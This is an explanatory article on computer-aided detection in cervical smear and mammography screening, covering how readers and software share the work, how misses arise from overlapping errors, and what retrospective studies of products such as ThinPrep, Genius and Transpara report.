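# Computer-aided detection with human confirmation in cervical and breast cancer screening

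## How smears and mammograms are read, and where software enters

Computer-aided detection (CAD) uses software to mark, rank or score medical images for signs of disease. Screening services have used it since the 1990s on cervical smears, which are microscope slides of cells from the neck of the womb, and on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The person who interprets the image, called the reader, is a cytoscreener or cytologist for smears and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer for mammograms. In most arrangements the reader confirms or rejects what the software finds, but in a few the software clears some images without anyone looking at them.

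Screening is for women without symptoms, so nearly every slide and mammogram is normal. The reader has to stay alert through a long run of normal images to catch the occasional one with a small sign of disease.

### From a smear to a biopsy

A nurse or doctor sweeps cells from the surface of the cervix. In the conventional method, she smears them directly onto a glass slide, where blood and mucus may cover them. In liquid-based cytology, she puts the sample into a preserving fluid, and a machine later spreads a thin, even layer of cells on the slide. As English laboratories adopted the liquid method, their share of inadequate samples fell from 9% in 2004–5 to 2.9% in 2007–8, according to *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011), a report on a randomised trial of automated reading in Greater Manchester. The even layer also suits software, and manufacturers developed the technique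 primarily for that purpose, according to *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*.

One slide holds 5,000 to 100,000 cells, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*. The reader moves the slide under the microscope field by field, looking for cells whose nuclei are too large, too dark or misshapen. There may be very few of them. In a test that the manufacturer Cytyc describes in *Imaging System*, some slides held only 5 to 20 cancer cells. English guidelines recommended no more than five hours a day at the microscope, with a break at least every two hours.

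In England around 2009, when laboratories were testing automated reading, a cytoscreener searched each woman's whole slide. If the cytoscreener found nothing, or too few usable cells, a colleague checked the slide again in 90 seconds, a step called "rapid review". If the cytoscreener suspected an abnormality, senior staff reviewed the slide and reported a grade, from borderline change through mild, moderate and severe dyskaryosis. (American laboratories use the Bethesda System, whose main grades are atypical cells, low-grade lesion and high-grade lesion.) Women with a moderate or severe grade went to colposcopy, where a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and can take a biopsy. A pathologist then graded any precancer in the tissue as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3. Doctors treat grade 2 and above, so studies of cervical screening use CIN2+, meaning grade 2 or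 worse on tissue, as the disease to find.

A low-grade smear was harder to act on. Some English sites, and the Manchester trial, used an HPV test to decide what to do next. The test detects the DNA of human papillomavirus, whose high-risk types cause virtually all cervical cancers. A woman with a mild abnormality went to colposcopy if she had the virus and could return to ordinary screening if she did not. Kitchener and colleagues report that about 6.7% of the 3.6 million women screened in England in 2008–9 had an abnormal result, and that only 28.9% of the 134,000 referrals to colposcopy followed a smear of moderate grade or worse.

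Many programmes have since reversed this sequence. They test for HPV first, as the World Health Organization recommends, and laboratories read smears mainly from women who test positive, as Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*. Readers in these programmes get fewer slides, and a larger share of those slides show disease, so results from the older sequence do not apply unchanged. In the United States, however, smears remain integral to screening as well as to triage, according to *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, and laboratories are short of people to read them.

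### From a mammogram to a biopsy

A standard screening examination consists of two X-ray images of each breast, one taken from above and one at an angle from the side. Some programmes use tomosynthesis, which builds a stack of thin slices from several exposures. The reader looks for masses, distorted tissue, differences between the breasts, and microcalcifications, which are specks of calcium that can indicate cancer when clustered. Among 930 cancers detected by screening, masses were the main sign in 67% and calcifications in 33%, according to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for the CAD product Second Look. Normal glandular tissue and tumours both appear white on the image, so normal tissue can hide a tumour or look like one.

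In many European programmes, two readers interpret each mammogram independently, which is called double reading. If both find it normal, the woman gets a letter and, two or three years later in most programmes, another invitation. If they disagree, or if either suspects cancer, a third reader may arbitrate or the readers may settle the case at a consensus meeting. The clinic may then recall the woman for more X-ray views, ultrasound and, if the suspicion remains, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

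American radiologists mostly read mammograms alone. The FDA noted in 2002 that double reading was uncommon, although studies reported that it raised sensitivity by 5–15%. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, point out that double reading doubles the human work, even though the vast majority of examinations are negative and many regions lack breast radiologists.

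A biopsy may show invasive cancer or ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells are still inside the milk ducts. Some DCIS and some invasive cancers would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, and detecting these is called overdiagnosis. Doctors can't tell at diagnosis which cases these are, so they treat nearly all the DCIS and invasive cancer they find. Because of overdiagnosis, a rise in the number of cancers a programme detects does not by itself prove benefit.

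The opposite failure shows up as an interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next is due. Some interval cancers grow fast after the mammogram, while others were already visible on it. The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers US screening found, another 20 went undetected until later. In about half of those, the radiologist had overlooked the signs, and in the other half the signs looked benign. Marks on a screen are an obvious remedy for overlooked signs, but when the signs look benign, the radiologist still has to judge them correctly.

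### The measures

An invented example shows how the usual measures of accuracy are related. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have breast cancer. A reading that finds 48 of the 60 has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also clears 9,443 of the 9,940 women without cancer, its specificity is 95%. The programme then recalls 545 women, of whom 48 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 9%. Of the 9,455 women with a negative result, 12 have cancer, so the negative predictive value is 99.9%.

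That last figure makes almost any test for a rare disease look good. A programme that cleared all 10,000 women without reading any images would be right 99.4% of the time. Because the disease is rare, small changes in specificity also affect many women. In this example, lowering specificity by one percentage point means recalling 99 more women who don't have cancer, whereas a one-point change in sensitivity changes the number of cancers detected by less than one.

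### What a person still examines

How much disease is missed depends most on how much of the image a person still looks at, though products also differ in optics, software and price. Seven arrangements cover the main uses.

| Arrangement | What a person examines | What no person need examine |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields of view (smears) | 22 or 10 small areas; the whole slide if any looks abnormal | The rest of the slide when all fields look normal |
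| Gallery of cells (smears) | Cell images beside a picture of the whole slide | Cells outside the gallery, unless the reader explores the picture |
| No further review (smears) | Slides above a risk threshold | Entire slides below it |
| Prompts (mammograms) | The whole mammogram, then the marked places again | Nothing |
| Triage (mammograms) | The whole mammogram, with the number of readers set by a score | A second reading at low scores, or in some designs any reading |
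| Software in place of one reader (mammograms) | The whole mammogram, once | The second reading, unless the two results conflict |
| Safety net (mammograms) | The whole mammogram, and again after an alert | Nothing |

The ThinPrep Imaging System is the best-known system that selects fields for the reader. Its scanner stores the coordinates of 22 fields of view on each slide. The reader puts the slide on a microscope with a motorised stage and steps through the fields with a keypad. If all 22 look normal, she may report the slide as negative. If she marks any of them, the microscope guides her over the entire layer of cells. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2009) estimate in *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* that readers avoid about 70% of the cell area on a negative slide this way. Slides that the scanner rejects must be read manually. In Cytyc's own study, it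 rejected 7.1% of slides, mostly because of air bubbles.

The FocalPoint Guided Screener follows the same plan with 10 fields, after an extra one to check the alignment (Khalbuss, Pantanowitz and Parwani, 2011, *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*). In both systems, a single abnormal cell in one field is enough for the reader to examine the whole slide. But if the selected fields leave out every abnormal cell, nothing prompts her to look further.

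With Genius, a newer system from Hologic, the reader views a gallery of 30 images of cells or cell clusters on a monitor. The images are in five rows of six, and she can call up six more for each row. The first four rows give priority to abnormal cells, then to cell types that help her judge whether the sample is adequate. The fifth row is for infectious organisms. The FDA tells users to always review the entire gallery, and to examine the glass slide under a microscope if they are still uncertain.

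It is less clear how much of the whole-slide image the reader must inspect. Under the FDA's instructions, the reader interprets the case after reviewing the gallery "and the digital images", but Hologic's product page, *Genius® Cervical AI*, advertises interpretation from the gallery alone. A reader who uses only the gallery sees at most 60 images from a slide that may hold 100,000 cells.

The FocalPoint Slide Profiler gives every slide a score from 0 to 1. A laboratory may classify up to 25% of slides, those with the lowest scores, as "no further review", which means it reports them as negative and archives them unread. The profiler ranks the rest in five groups by risk. It also helps with quality control. US rules require laboratories to recheck a random 10% of negative slides, and FocalPoint instead selects the 15% it ranked highest among the slides that readers had called negative.

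Mammography started with a more cautious arrangement. With ImageChecker and Second Look, the two early American products, the radiologist first reads the films as usual and decides whether the woman needs further tests. The radiologist then looks at the software's prompts, on a monitor or a paper printout, and rechecks those places on the original films. Because the full reading comes first, the software should not make the radiologist more likely to miss a cancer it fails to mark. The FDA made this argument when it approved Second Look, with the condition that radiologists use the product as its label directs. A radiologist who looks at the printout first, or who drops a suspicion because no mark confirms it, loses that protection.

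The last three arrangements in the table developed around double reading. In triage, a programme might send low-scoring examinations to one reader and high-scoring ones to two. Yao and Chae describe a bolder proposal by Moshina and colleagues for the Norwegian programme, in which software scores every examination first and only the high-risk ones go to a radiologist for a second read. Where software replaces one of the two readers, any disagreement between its result and the remaining reader's goes to arbitration, as it would between two readers. With a safety net, readers work as usual, but if they call a mammogram normal and the software gives it a high score, an alert prompts them to look again. Tourasse and colleagues have studied a version of this in the French programme. Services can also combine arrangements, for instance by using one score both to allocate readers and to place prompts.

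### How the software scores an image

Engineers chose the features that the older programs used, as the FDA's account of Second Look shows. A laser scanner first digitised the films. To find microcalcifications, the program filtered the image to make small bright spots stand out, separated each spot from its background by comparing it with the local brightness, and checked its shape. It then grouped spots so that each lay within 3 millimetres of another, and kept only groups of more than three spots. To find masses, it used a coarser copy of the image, applied a filter that emphasised bright, roughly round regions, and compared their size and shape with reference values. A final stage assessed all the candidates from a woman's images together and passed on the set most likely to contain a cancer. The FDA warned that many of the marks would still fall on harmless tissue.

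The older smear systems worked similarly. The ThinPrep Imaging System selects fields by cell features and how dark the nuclei are, and it accepts only slides stained with the manufacturer's own stain. FocalPoint scores each field for single cells, groups and thick groups, then combines the field scores into a slide score. *AI in Cervical Cancer Cytology Diagnostics* classes both as rule-based image analysis. Some systems of this generation also used neural networks, which are programs that learn a classification from examples. PAPNET, an early smear system, relied on them, and SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* mentions one inside ImageChecker.

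With deep learning, training now produces the features as well as the final classification. A convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, passes the image through many layers of small numerical filters. The filters start with arbitrary values. Developers feed in images with known answers, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the filters to reduce the error. The early layers come to respond to edges and spots, the later ones to larger patterns, and the last layer gives a score for each category. Developers may train on individual cells that experts have labelled, or only on the diagnosis for a whole slide, which is easier to collect but provides less information about where the abnormality is.

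Genius applies such a network to a scan of more than six billion pixels and sorts the objects it selects into the rows of the gallery. Hologic has locked the algorithm, so it does not keep learning from the slides of the laboratories that use it. In mammography, a network can condense the images into one score for the whole examination. Triage and the safety net both depend on such a score, and someone must choose the threshold. Lowering it misses fewer cancers but produces more second readings or alerts.

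Cells on a slide lie at different depths, so a scanner that records only one plane of focus may blur an important cell. Stanek-Widera and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to store several planes, which takes longer and uses more disk space. The other is to merge them into one sharp composite, which is what Genius does, according to *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*.

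### From PAPNET to current systems

Attempts to automate smear reading began in the 1950s, but thick, unevenly dried smears hampered them for decades. In the 1990s the FDA approved two systems, PAPNET and AutoPap 300 QC, to recheck smears that people had already read. The mammography safety net has revived the same idea. Laboratories using PAPNET sent their slides to a central scanning station and got back images on tape or CD-ROM. Pantanowitz and colleagues write that PAPNET left the American market largely because of its logistics and its high cost per abnormal case found.

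After AutoPap's makers changed its algorithm, the FDA approved it in 1998 for primary screening of conventional smears, which allowed the software to clear a slide by itself. The FDA approved it for SurePath, one of the two main liquid-based methods, in 2001, and after a series of mergers AutoPap became FocalPoint. The FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System on 6 June 2003, according to Innolitics' *ThinPrep (R) Imaging System*, a copy of the agency's record. ImageChecker, the first commercial CAD system for mammograms, received approval in June 1998, and Second Look in January 2002.

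The newer generation reached the market from the late 2010s. The FDA cleared the mammography product Transpara in December 2019 and the fourth version of MammoScreen in July 2025, according to a list of FDA decisions in Innolitics' *Second Look*. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* reports that Genius obtained its European CE mark in 2021 and FDA authorisation in 2024. European laboratories can also buy CytoProcessor and SureView, and large programmes in China have used a system from the company Landing. In May 2026 Stanek-Widera and colleagues still listed the older smear systems, the ThinPrep Imaging System and FocalPoint, among the commercial products.

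## How a two-stage reading misses disease

A screening programme can miss disease at every step from taking the sample to the final decision. Software changes how likely each miss is and adds two that can't happen when a reader works alone. The reader may never see an abnormality because the software did not select it, or she may dismiss one because the software did not mark it.

### Where disease escapes

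Some disease is missed because the slide or mammogram doesn't show it. The brush may pass over the lesion, or a tumour may look the same as the tissue around it. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, had three pathologists reread Polish slides that laboratories had called negative up to 42 months before a diagnosis of cervical cancer. They counted a slide as truly negative if it held no abnormal cells. *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease* describes a similar English review of 3,759 slides first reported as normal, in which 45% were still judged normal, 11% were inadequate and 44% showed abnormalities. When radiologists in a Swiss breast screening programme reviewed the mammograms taken before interval cancers, they saw no abnormality in 68.9%, according to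 *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Such shares depend heavily on whether the reviewers know that a cancer followed.

Even when the signs of disease are in the image, the software may fail to present them, which is a location error. On a smear, the abnormal cells lie outside the selected fields or the gallery. On a mammogram, the software may place no prompts, or it may prompt only harmless places, which makes the image look like the many normal ones that carry false prompts.

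An interpretation error occurs when the reader looks at the right place and dismisses it. Pathologists who compare smears with later biopsies similarly divide discrepancies into sampling, screening and interpretive types, as *Cervical Cytology–Histology Correlation Based on the American Society of Cytopathology Guideline (2017)* notes.

A reader may also miss an abnormality because it has no prompt. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues call this an error of omission, a term from studies of pilots, and describe three ways it could happen. The reader may search unprompted mammograms less carefully. She may notice an ambiguous shadow, see that the software has not marked it, and dismiss it. Or she may recall fewer borderline cases on her first look because she knows that prompts will follow. In this last case she never changes a decision after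 seeing the prompts, so requiring her to read the films first would not prevent the miss. Experiments, including *The message matters*, have confirmed that readers miss more cancers when the software gives no warning.

When two readings disagree, the people who settle the case can overrule a flag on a woman who has cancer. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that 23% of the screen-detected cancers in the Norwegian programme had a negative score from one of the two readers. Women whose mammograms were discussed and dismissed at the consensus meeting had higher odds of a later cancer than women whom both readers had cleared. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes 93 women with cancer whom the software flagged but the arbitrators did not recall. Of their cancers, 13 were screen-detected,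 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round.

Some of those flags were right only by luck. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and the software had failed to locate it in 36 of those 84. In these cases, the arbitrators may have been right to reject the mark even though the woman had cancer. Readers also make lucky recalls. In 5,839 reports on mammograms showing cancer, Alberdi and colleagues found that about 13.5% of the recalls were based on a harmless feature. A study that only records whether a woman with cancer was flagged counts all of these as successes.

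Doctors can also miss cancer after a recall. In the Swiss programme, the consensus conference had discussed 26.1% of the interval cancers at the previous screen, and doctors had investigated further in 13.5% without finding the cancer.

### When the reader sees only what the software selects

For selected fields of view, and for a gallery that the reader does not go beyond, the disease has to pass two hurdles in turn:

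Sensitivity = P(selected) × P(recognised given selected)

P(selected) is the share of diseased slides on which the software presents at least one abnormal area. P(recognised given selected) is the share of those slides on which the reader recognises the abnormality. Suppose the software selects an abnormal cell on 95% of diseased slides, and the reader recognises it on 90% of those. Together they detect 85.5% of diseased slides, and even a perfect reader could not raise that above 95%.

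The formula applies to slides that contain abnormal cells. To measure how many women with CIN2+ are found, it must also be multiplied by the share of these women whose slides contain abnormal cells. For "no further review", P(selected) is the share of diseased slides that the software ranks above the threshold, and the second factor is the probability that the reader detects the abnormality when reading the whole of such a slide.

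The second factor, the reader's sensitivity, has to be measured on the images the software selects. Her sensitivity in ordinary whole-slide reading is a valid substitute only if the slides the software selects are as hard for her as the ones it doesn't. The software may well pick out the most conspicuous cells, in which case she will do better on the selected slides than her average suggests. She may also do better because she has only 22 fields to look at, or worse because she can't see the surrounding context.

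May (1974) treated screening errors as linked probabilities before any of these products existed. In *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests*, he derived equations connecting the error rates of smear tests and showed from published data how uncertain the estimates were.

### When prompts supplement a full reading

With prompts, the reader still examines the whole mammogram, so the calculation starts from what she finds alone:

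Sensitivity with prompts = unaided sensitivity + cancers rescued by accepted prompts − cancers lost through reliance on silence

A software prompt can add a detection only when it marks a cancer the reader would have missed alone. A reader who relies on the absence of a prompt can also miss a cancer she would otherwise have found, if the software fails to mark it. The number of cancers gained and lost in these ways depends on how the reader's errors overlap with the software's.

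In a hypothetical group of 100 women with cancer, a reader finds 75 of the cancers unaided and software prompts 90. The table shows two ways of dividing the 100 that fit these figures. In the middle column, the reader's and software's errors are independent, so the software prompts 90% of the cancers the reader finds and 90% of those she misses. In the right-hand column, the reader and software tend to miss the same cancers.

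| Cancers out of 100 | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reader finds, software prompts | 67.5 | 74 |
| Reader finds, software does not prompt | 7.5 | 1 |
| Reader misses, software prompts | 22.5 | 16 |
| Both miss | 2.5 | 9 |

If the errors are independent, the software prompts 22.5 of the 25 cancers that the reader misses. If she accepts half of those prompts, she finds about 11 more cancers, for a total of 86. But if she also dismisses everything the software doesn't prompt, she loses the 7.5 cancers that she would have found on her own, and the total falls to about 79. If the errors overlap, accepting half of the useful prompts adds 8 cancers, for a total of 83. If she also dismisses everything unprompted, she can lose only 1 of these, which leaves 82.

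Overlap between the cancers the reader misses and those the software misses therefore limits both the help and the harm. The two accuracies, 75% and 90%, are a poor guide to the pair's performance, which also depends on which cancers each misses and how the reader responds to the software. If the software prompts every cancer the reader misses, and she accepts those prompts and keeps her own findings where there is no prompt, the pair finds all 100 cancers. If she instead rejects those prompts and dismisses her own findings where there is no prompt, she may find only 65.

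The formula is still a simplification. A reader may find a cancer without the software and then dismiss it in the aided reading even though the software correctly prompts it, perhaps because obviously false prompts surround it. Alberdi and colleagues found many instances of readers doing worse on correctly prompted cancers.

### How far errors overlap in practice

In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) analysed the decisions of 50 readers who had examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without ImageChecker. The readers and the software tended to miss the same cancers. Without the software, the readers made 2,994 decisions on cancers and got 741 wrong. The software had correctly marked the cancer in only 314 (42%) of those 741 errors, although it had marked about 75% of the cancers in the set. Had the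 errors been independent, it would have marked the cancer in about 556 of them.

From the same figures, the prompts could have raised sensitivity by at most 10.5 percentage points, from 75.3% to 85.7%, if the readers had accepted every correct prompt and still found every cancer they detected unaided. If the software's errors had been independent of the readers', sensitivity could have reached nearly 94%. The trial found no significant change in average sensitivity. For a different set of mammograms, Warren Burhenne and colleagues had estimated a possible gain of 16.2 points, because the software could have helped with 77% of the missed cancers. The overlap between the readers' and the software's errors therefore depends on the set of cases as well as the product.

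Newer software has the same problem. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed in a programme with double reading. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites their work as evidence that radiologists and software partly share a blind spot, since lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for the software. It adds that, as far as its authors know, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not require developers to show how often their software fails on the same cases as clinicians.

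Two reading methods can also detect nearly the same number of cancers but miss different ones. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) reports on CADET II, an English trial in which most of 31,057 mammograms had both a double reading and a reading by one person with CAD. Of the 227 cancers detected, double reading recalled 199 and the single reader with CAD recalled 198. If all 227 were recalled by at least one of the two methods, then 57 were recalled by only one.

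When the software clears mammograms before anyone reads them, the clinic recalls a woman only if both the software and the reader flag her. Screening then finds more cancers if their errors overlap than if they are independent (74 rather than 67.5 in the worked example). Overlap has the opposite effect when a flag from either is enough for recall, reducing the number of cancers found from 97.5 to 91.

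Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that a stronger correlation between the software's and the reader's scores on cancers raises sensitivity at a given specificity when the software rules women out first, but lowers it when a flag from either one is enough. The proof covers a broad class of copulas, which are functions that combine two separate distributions of scores into a joint one with a chosen degree of dependence.

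They then measured the correlation between radiologists' assessments and software scores in three sets of mammograms, from Atlanta, Stockholm and the Netherlands. The correlation was 0.40, 0.67 and 0.45 for cancers, but much weaker for women without cancer, at 0.09, 0.07 and 0.29. These are rough estimates, because radiologists in the first two sets recorded only coarse categories or a yes-or-no answer.

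In the Atlanta data, assuming that the software and the radiologists err independently underestimates how many cancers they find together. Alone, the radiologists found 76.3% of the cancers, and at one threshold the software passed 85% on to them. If their errors were independent, the pair would find 65%, but the actual figure was 69.7%. Specificity rose from 76.8% to 88.2%, almost exactly what independence predicts, which fits the weak correlation on normal images. The test set had only 119 cancer images, and the calculation assumes that radiologists would judge as before once the software had removed the easiest cases. Mastrianni and colleagues call that assumption unlikely.

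### Modelling reader and software as one system

Reliability engineers have long known that using two programs for the same calculation protects against errors only if the programs fail on different inputs. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this idea to mammography and presents two models.

The "parallel detection" model follows the procedure on the product's label. Reader and software search the mammogram separately, and the reader then judges everything that either has found. Let M be the probability that the software fails to prompt the cancer, H the probability that the reader overlooks it, and C the probability that she misjudges it once it has come to her attention. With independent failures:

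P(missed cancer) = M × H + C × (1 − M × H)

If the reader in the worked example overlooks 15 of the 100 cancers and misjudges 12% of the other 85, she misses about 25 in all. Adding software with M = 0.1 cuts the expected misses to 13. Perfect software would cut them only to 12, because she would still misjudge 12% of the cancers.

The software and the human reader are unlikely to miss cancers independently, since some mammograms are harder than others for both. If the software misses a fraction M of cancers and the reader misses a fraction H, the chance that both miss a cancer is M × H plus the covariance of their miss probabilities across cases. The covariance is positive if they tend to miss the same cancers, and negative if each tends to catch the cancers the other misses.

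Strigini and colleagues doubted that even this corrected model describes real reading. Readers may search differently when they know prompts are coming. They may also judge a feature differently if a prompt drew their attention to it than if they found it themselves. Noticing and judging may not even be separate mental steps, in which case no study could measure H and C separately.

Their "sequential" model drops these assumptions. It asks only how often the reader misses a cancer when the software has prompted it correctly, and how often when it has not:

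P(missed cancer) = P(missed given prompted) × P(prompted) + P(missed given not prompted) × P(not prompted)

An analyst applies the formula to each class of cases and then weights each result by how common that class is. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with invented but realistic numbers.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share in practice | 90% | 10% |
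| Software fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when software succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when software fails | 18% | 90% |

The reader misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in practice, only because difficult cancers are rarer in practice. If the software failed a tenth as often on easy cancers, misses in practice would fall only to 18.7%, because the reader does almost as well on easy cancers without a correct prompt. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower misses to 17.1%. Even if the software never failed, readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers unless their own performance improved.

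The model depends on the difference between the last two rows, which is 4 points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones. Strigini and colleagues present this difference as an index of the software's importance, but they warn that it may not measure the software's influence, because a class may mix easier cancers, on which both reader and software succeed, with harder ones, on which both fail. In the ImageChecker readings, the difference was 43 points even among readers who had not seen the software's output. They missed 14% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 57% of those it had not.

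The model is also limited to missed cancers, although the same equations could describe false alarms. It depends on classes of cases that behave alike in the trial and in practice, which are hard to define. It predicts small changes better than large ones, because readers may grow complacent as the software improves, or learn where it tends to fail. But software failures on cancers are so rare in screening that readers may see too few to learn much.

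Drawing on the models, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that developers could tune prompts towards the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, even if this somewhat lowers the software's average accuracy. They offer this as a possibility to explore, and the gain would depend on the algorithms. It would suit prompting better than ruling women out, because when software rules women out, the programme benefits if the cancers that the reader can recognise are sent to the reader.

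### False alarms when cancer is rare

If we again screen 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer, software that prompts 90% of the cancers gives 54 true prompts. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that older CAD produced between one and two false prompts per case on average. Even at one per woman, the reader faces about 10,000 false prompts, so about one prompt in 186 marks a cancer. In a test set where a third of the women have cancer, about one in four of the same software's prompts would mark a cancer.

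Most of the 54 true prompts mark cancers that the reader has already found. If she finds 75% unaided, she misses 15 of the 60. If the errors are independent and she accepts half of the prompts on cancers she missed, she finds about 7 more, and has to look at roughly 1,500 false prompts for each. If the errors overlap as in the earlier table, she finds about 5 more, with more than 2,000 false prompts for each. She must also dismiss almost every false prompt, because if she wrongly accepts one in 100, in women she would not otherwise have recalled, the clinic recalls about 100 more women without cancer.

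This burden of false prompts can lower sensitivity as well as specificity. When most mammograms have false prompts, the absence of any prompt becomes more informative than the presence of one. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a reader who is reassured when there are no prompts may be reasoning correctly from experience, and that she would discard real information if she followed a rule to ignore their absence. The rule protects the few women whose cancers the software misses, but readers may not be able to follow it.

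Current software flags far fewer women, but lowering its threshold still adds many flags for each additional cancer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software flagged 102 of 115 cancers, and about 8.3% of the women it flagged had cancer. The investigators also calculated the effect of a rule that added densities with the next-lower score and left out some calcifications. It would have flagged 1,759 women, of whom 107 (6.1%) had cancer. The consensus conference would have had about 530 more flagged women to discuss for five additional cancers.

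## Retrospective accuracy tests and reader studies

Before clinics adopt CAD, investigators usually test it on archived slides or mammograms. In a retrospective accuracy test, they run the software on images from women whose outcomes they already know and compare its results with the decisions readers made at the time. In a reader study, they recruit readers to interpret the same images with and without the software's help. Many reader studies use a crossover design, in which readers first interpret half the images with help and half without, then switch the halves after a "washout" of several weeks meant to let them forget the cases.

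Most current software gives a score, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on the chosen threshold. Investigators therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. Perfect software has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. To compare software with readers who only decide whether to recall a woman, investigators can set the software's threshold so that its sensitivity matches the readers' and then compare specificity.

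### Archived mammograms

*Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the DREAM challenge, an open contest in which 126 teams wrote programs to detect breast cancer. The teams never saw the contest's images. They submitted their programs to the organisers, who trained and tested them on 144,231 examinations from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health provider. The organisers then ran the best 20 on 166,578 examinations from the Stockholm region. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy showed it within 12 months of the mammogram.

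| | Washington | Stockholm (first reader) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' sensitivity, matched by the programs | 85.9% | 77.1% |
| Specificity of the best single program | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Specificity of eight programs combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| Specificity of the radiologists | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Specificity of eight programs and a radiologist combined | 92.0% | 98.5% |

At the American radiologists' sensitivity, the best single program would have recalled about a third of the women without cancer, whereas the radiologists recalled just under a tenth. The last row of the table comes from a statistical formula that combines the eight scores and the radiologist's decision into a new score. The programs' scores evidently contained useful information that the radiologists' decisions lacked, but the radiologists never saw the scores, and a radiologist who did might use them less well than the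 formula. The formula also did not improve on Swedish double reading with consensus, which had a specificity of 98.5% alone and 98.1% with the programs. Schaffter and colleagues think this is probably because they had fitted the formula to the decisions of single radiologists.

Also in 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google and partner institutions published a more favourable result in *Nature*. Their program identified cancer about as accurately as expert radiologists on mammograms from almost 26,000 British and just over 3,000 American women, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study*. A year later, Freeman and colleagues reviewed the field in the *BMJ* and concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to judge how accurate AI would be in a screening programme.

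In 2023 the Radiological Society of North America held another contest, which drew 1,687 teams, according to AuntMinnie's *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*. Chen and colleagues assessed the entries on more than 10,000 examinations. Particle.news' *Ensembled AI Models Approach Radiologist‐Level Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the median program had a sensitivity of 27.6% and a specificity of 98.7%. It recalled 1.7% of women, so its low sensitivity is partly due to a high threshold for recall. Combining the ten best programs raised sensitivity to 67.8%. Commercial products may do better than these contest entries.

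### Which cancers count

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's program on mammograms from 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015–2016. The program's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%.

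These sensitivities are lower than the 85.9% of the American radiologists in the DREAM challenge, but Kelly and colleagues counted more cancers. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next three-yearly screen. Of the 2,001 cancers, readers had found 876 at the original screen, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next screen. The program's sensitivity for the 876 alone was 91.3%.

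Counting only screen-detected cancers favours the human readers, because a cancer enters the count only if they found it. The software can at best equal their combined performance, and any cancer that it alone flags counts as a false alarm. This is verification bias, which arises when only people flagged by a test receive the examination that confirms whether they have the disease.

Long follow-up reduces this problem but can make the software look more accurate than it is. A flag on a woman who develops cancer three years later counts as correct, even if a clinic would have found nothing when she was screened. Kelly and colleagues report that the program flagged 25.0% of the women with interval cancers. Among those flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% of cases and, where the tumour's position was recorded, the tumour itself in 58.1%. So it marked the right spot for roughly one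 interval cancer in seven, and some of those tumours may still have been too small or indistinct for a clinic to confirm.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent comparison of a commercial program with trained readers, carried out at the University of Nottingham. The researchers ran the program on 1,200 British screening mammograms that 1,258 trained readers had interpreted for a national quality assurance scheme. To account for flags that were right by luck, they scored the readers and the program both by breast and by the position of their marks.

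Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a retrospective study of Transpara in 42,236 examinations, which also counted interval and future cancers. Sensitivity was 46.9% for one radiologist, 51.7% for two, and 60.2% for one radiologist combined with the software. If a flag from either the radiologist or the software is enough for recall, adding the software cannot lower sensitivity, so a programme also needs to know how many more women it would recall.

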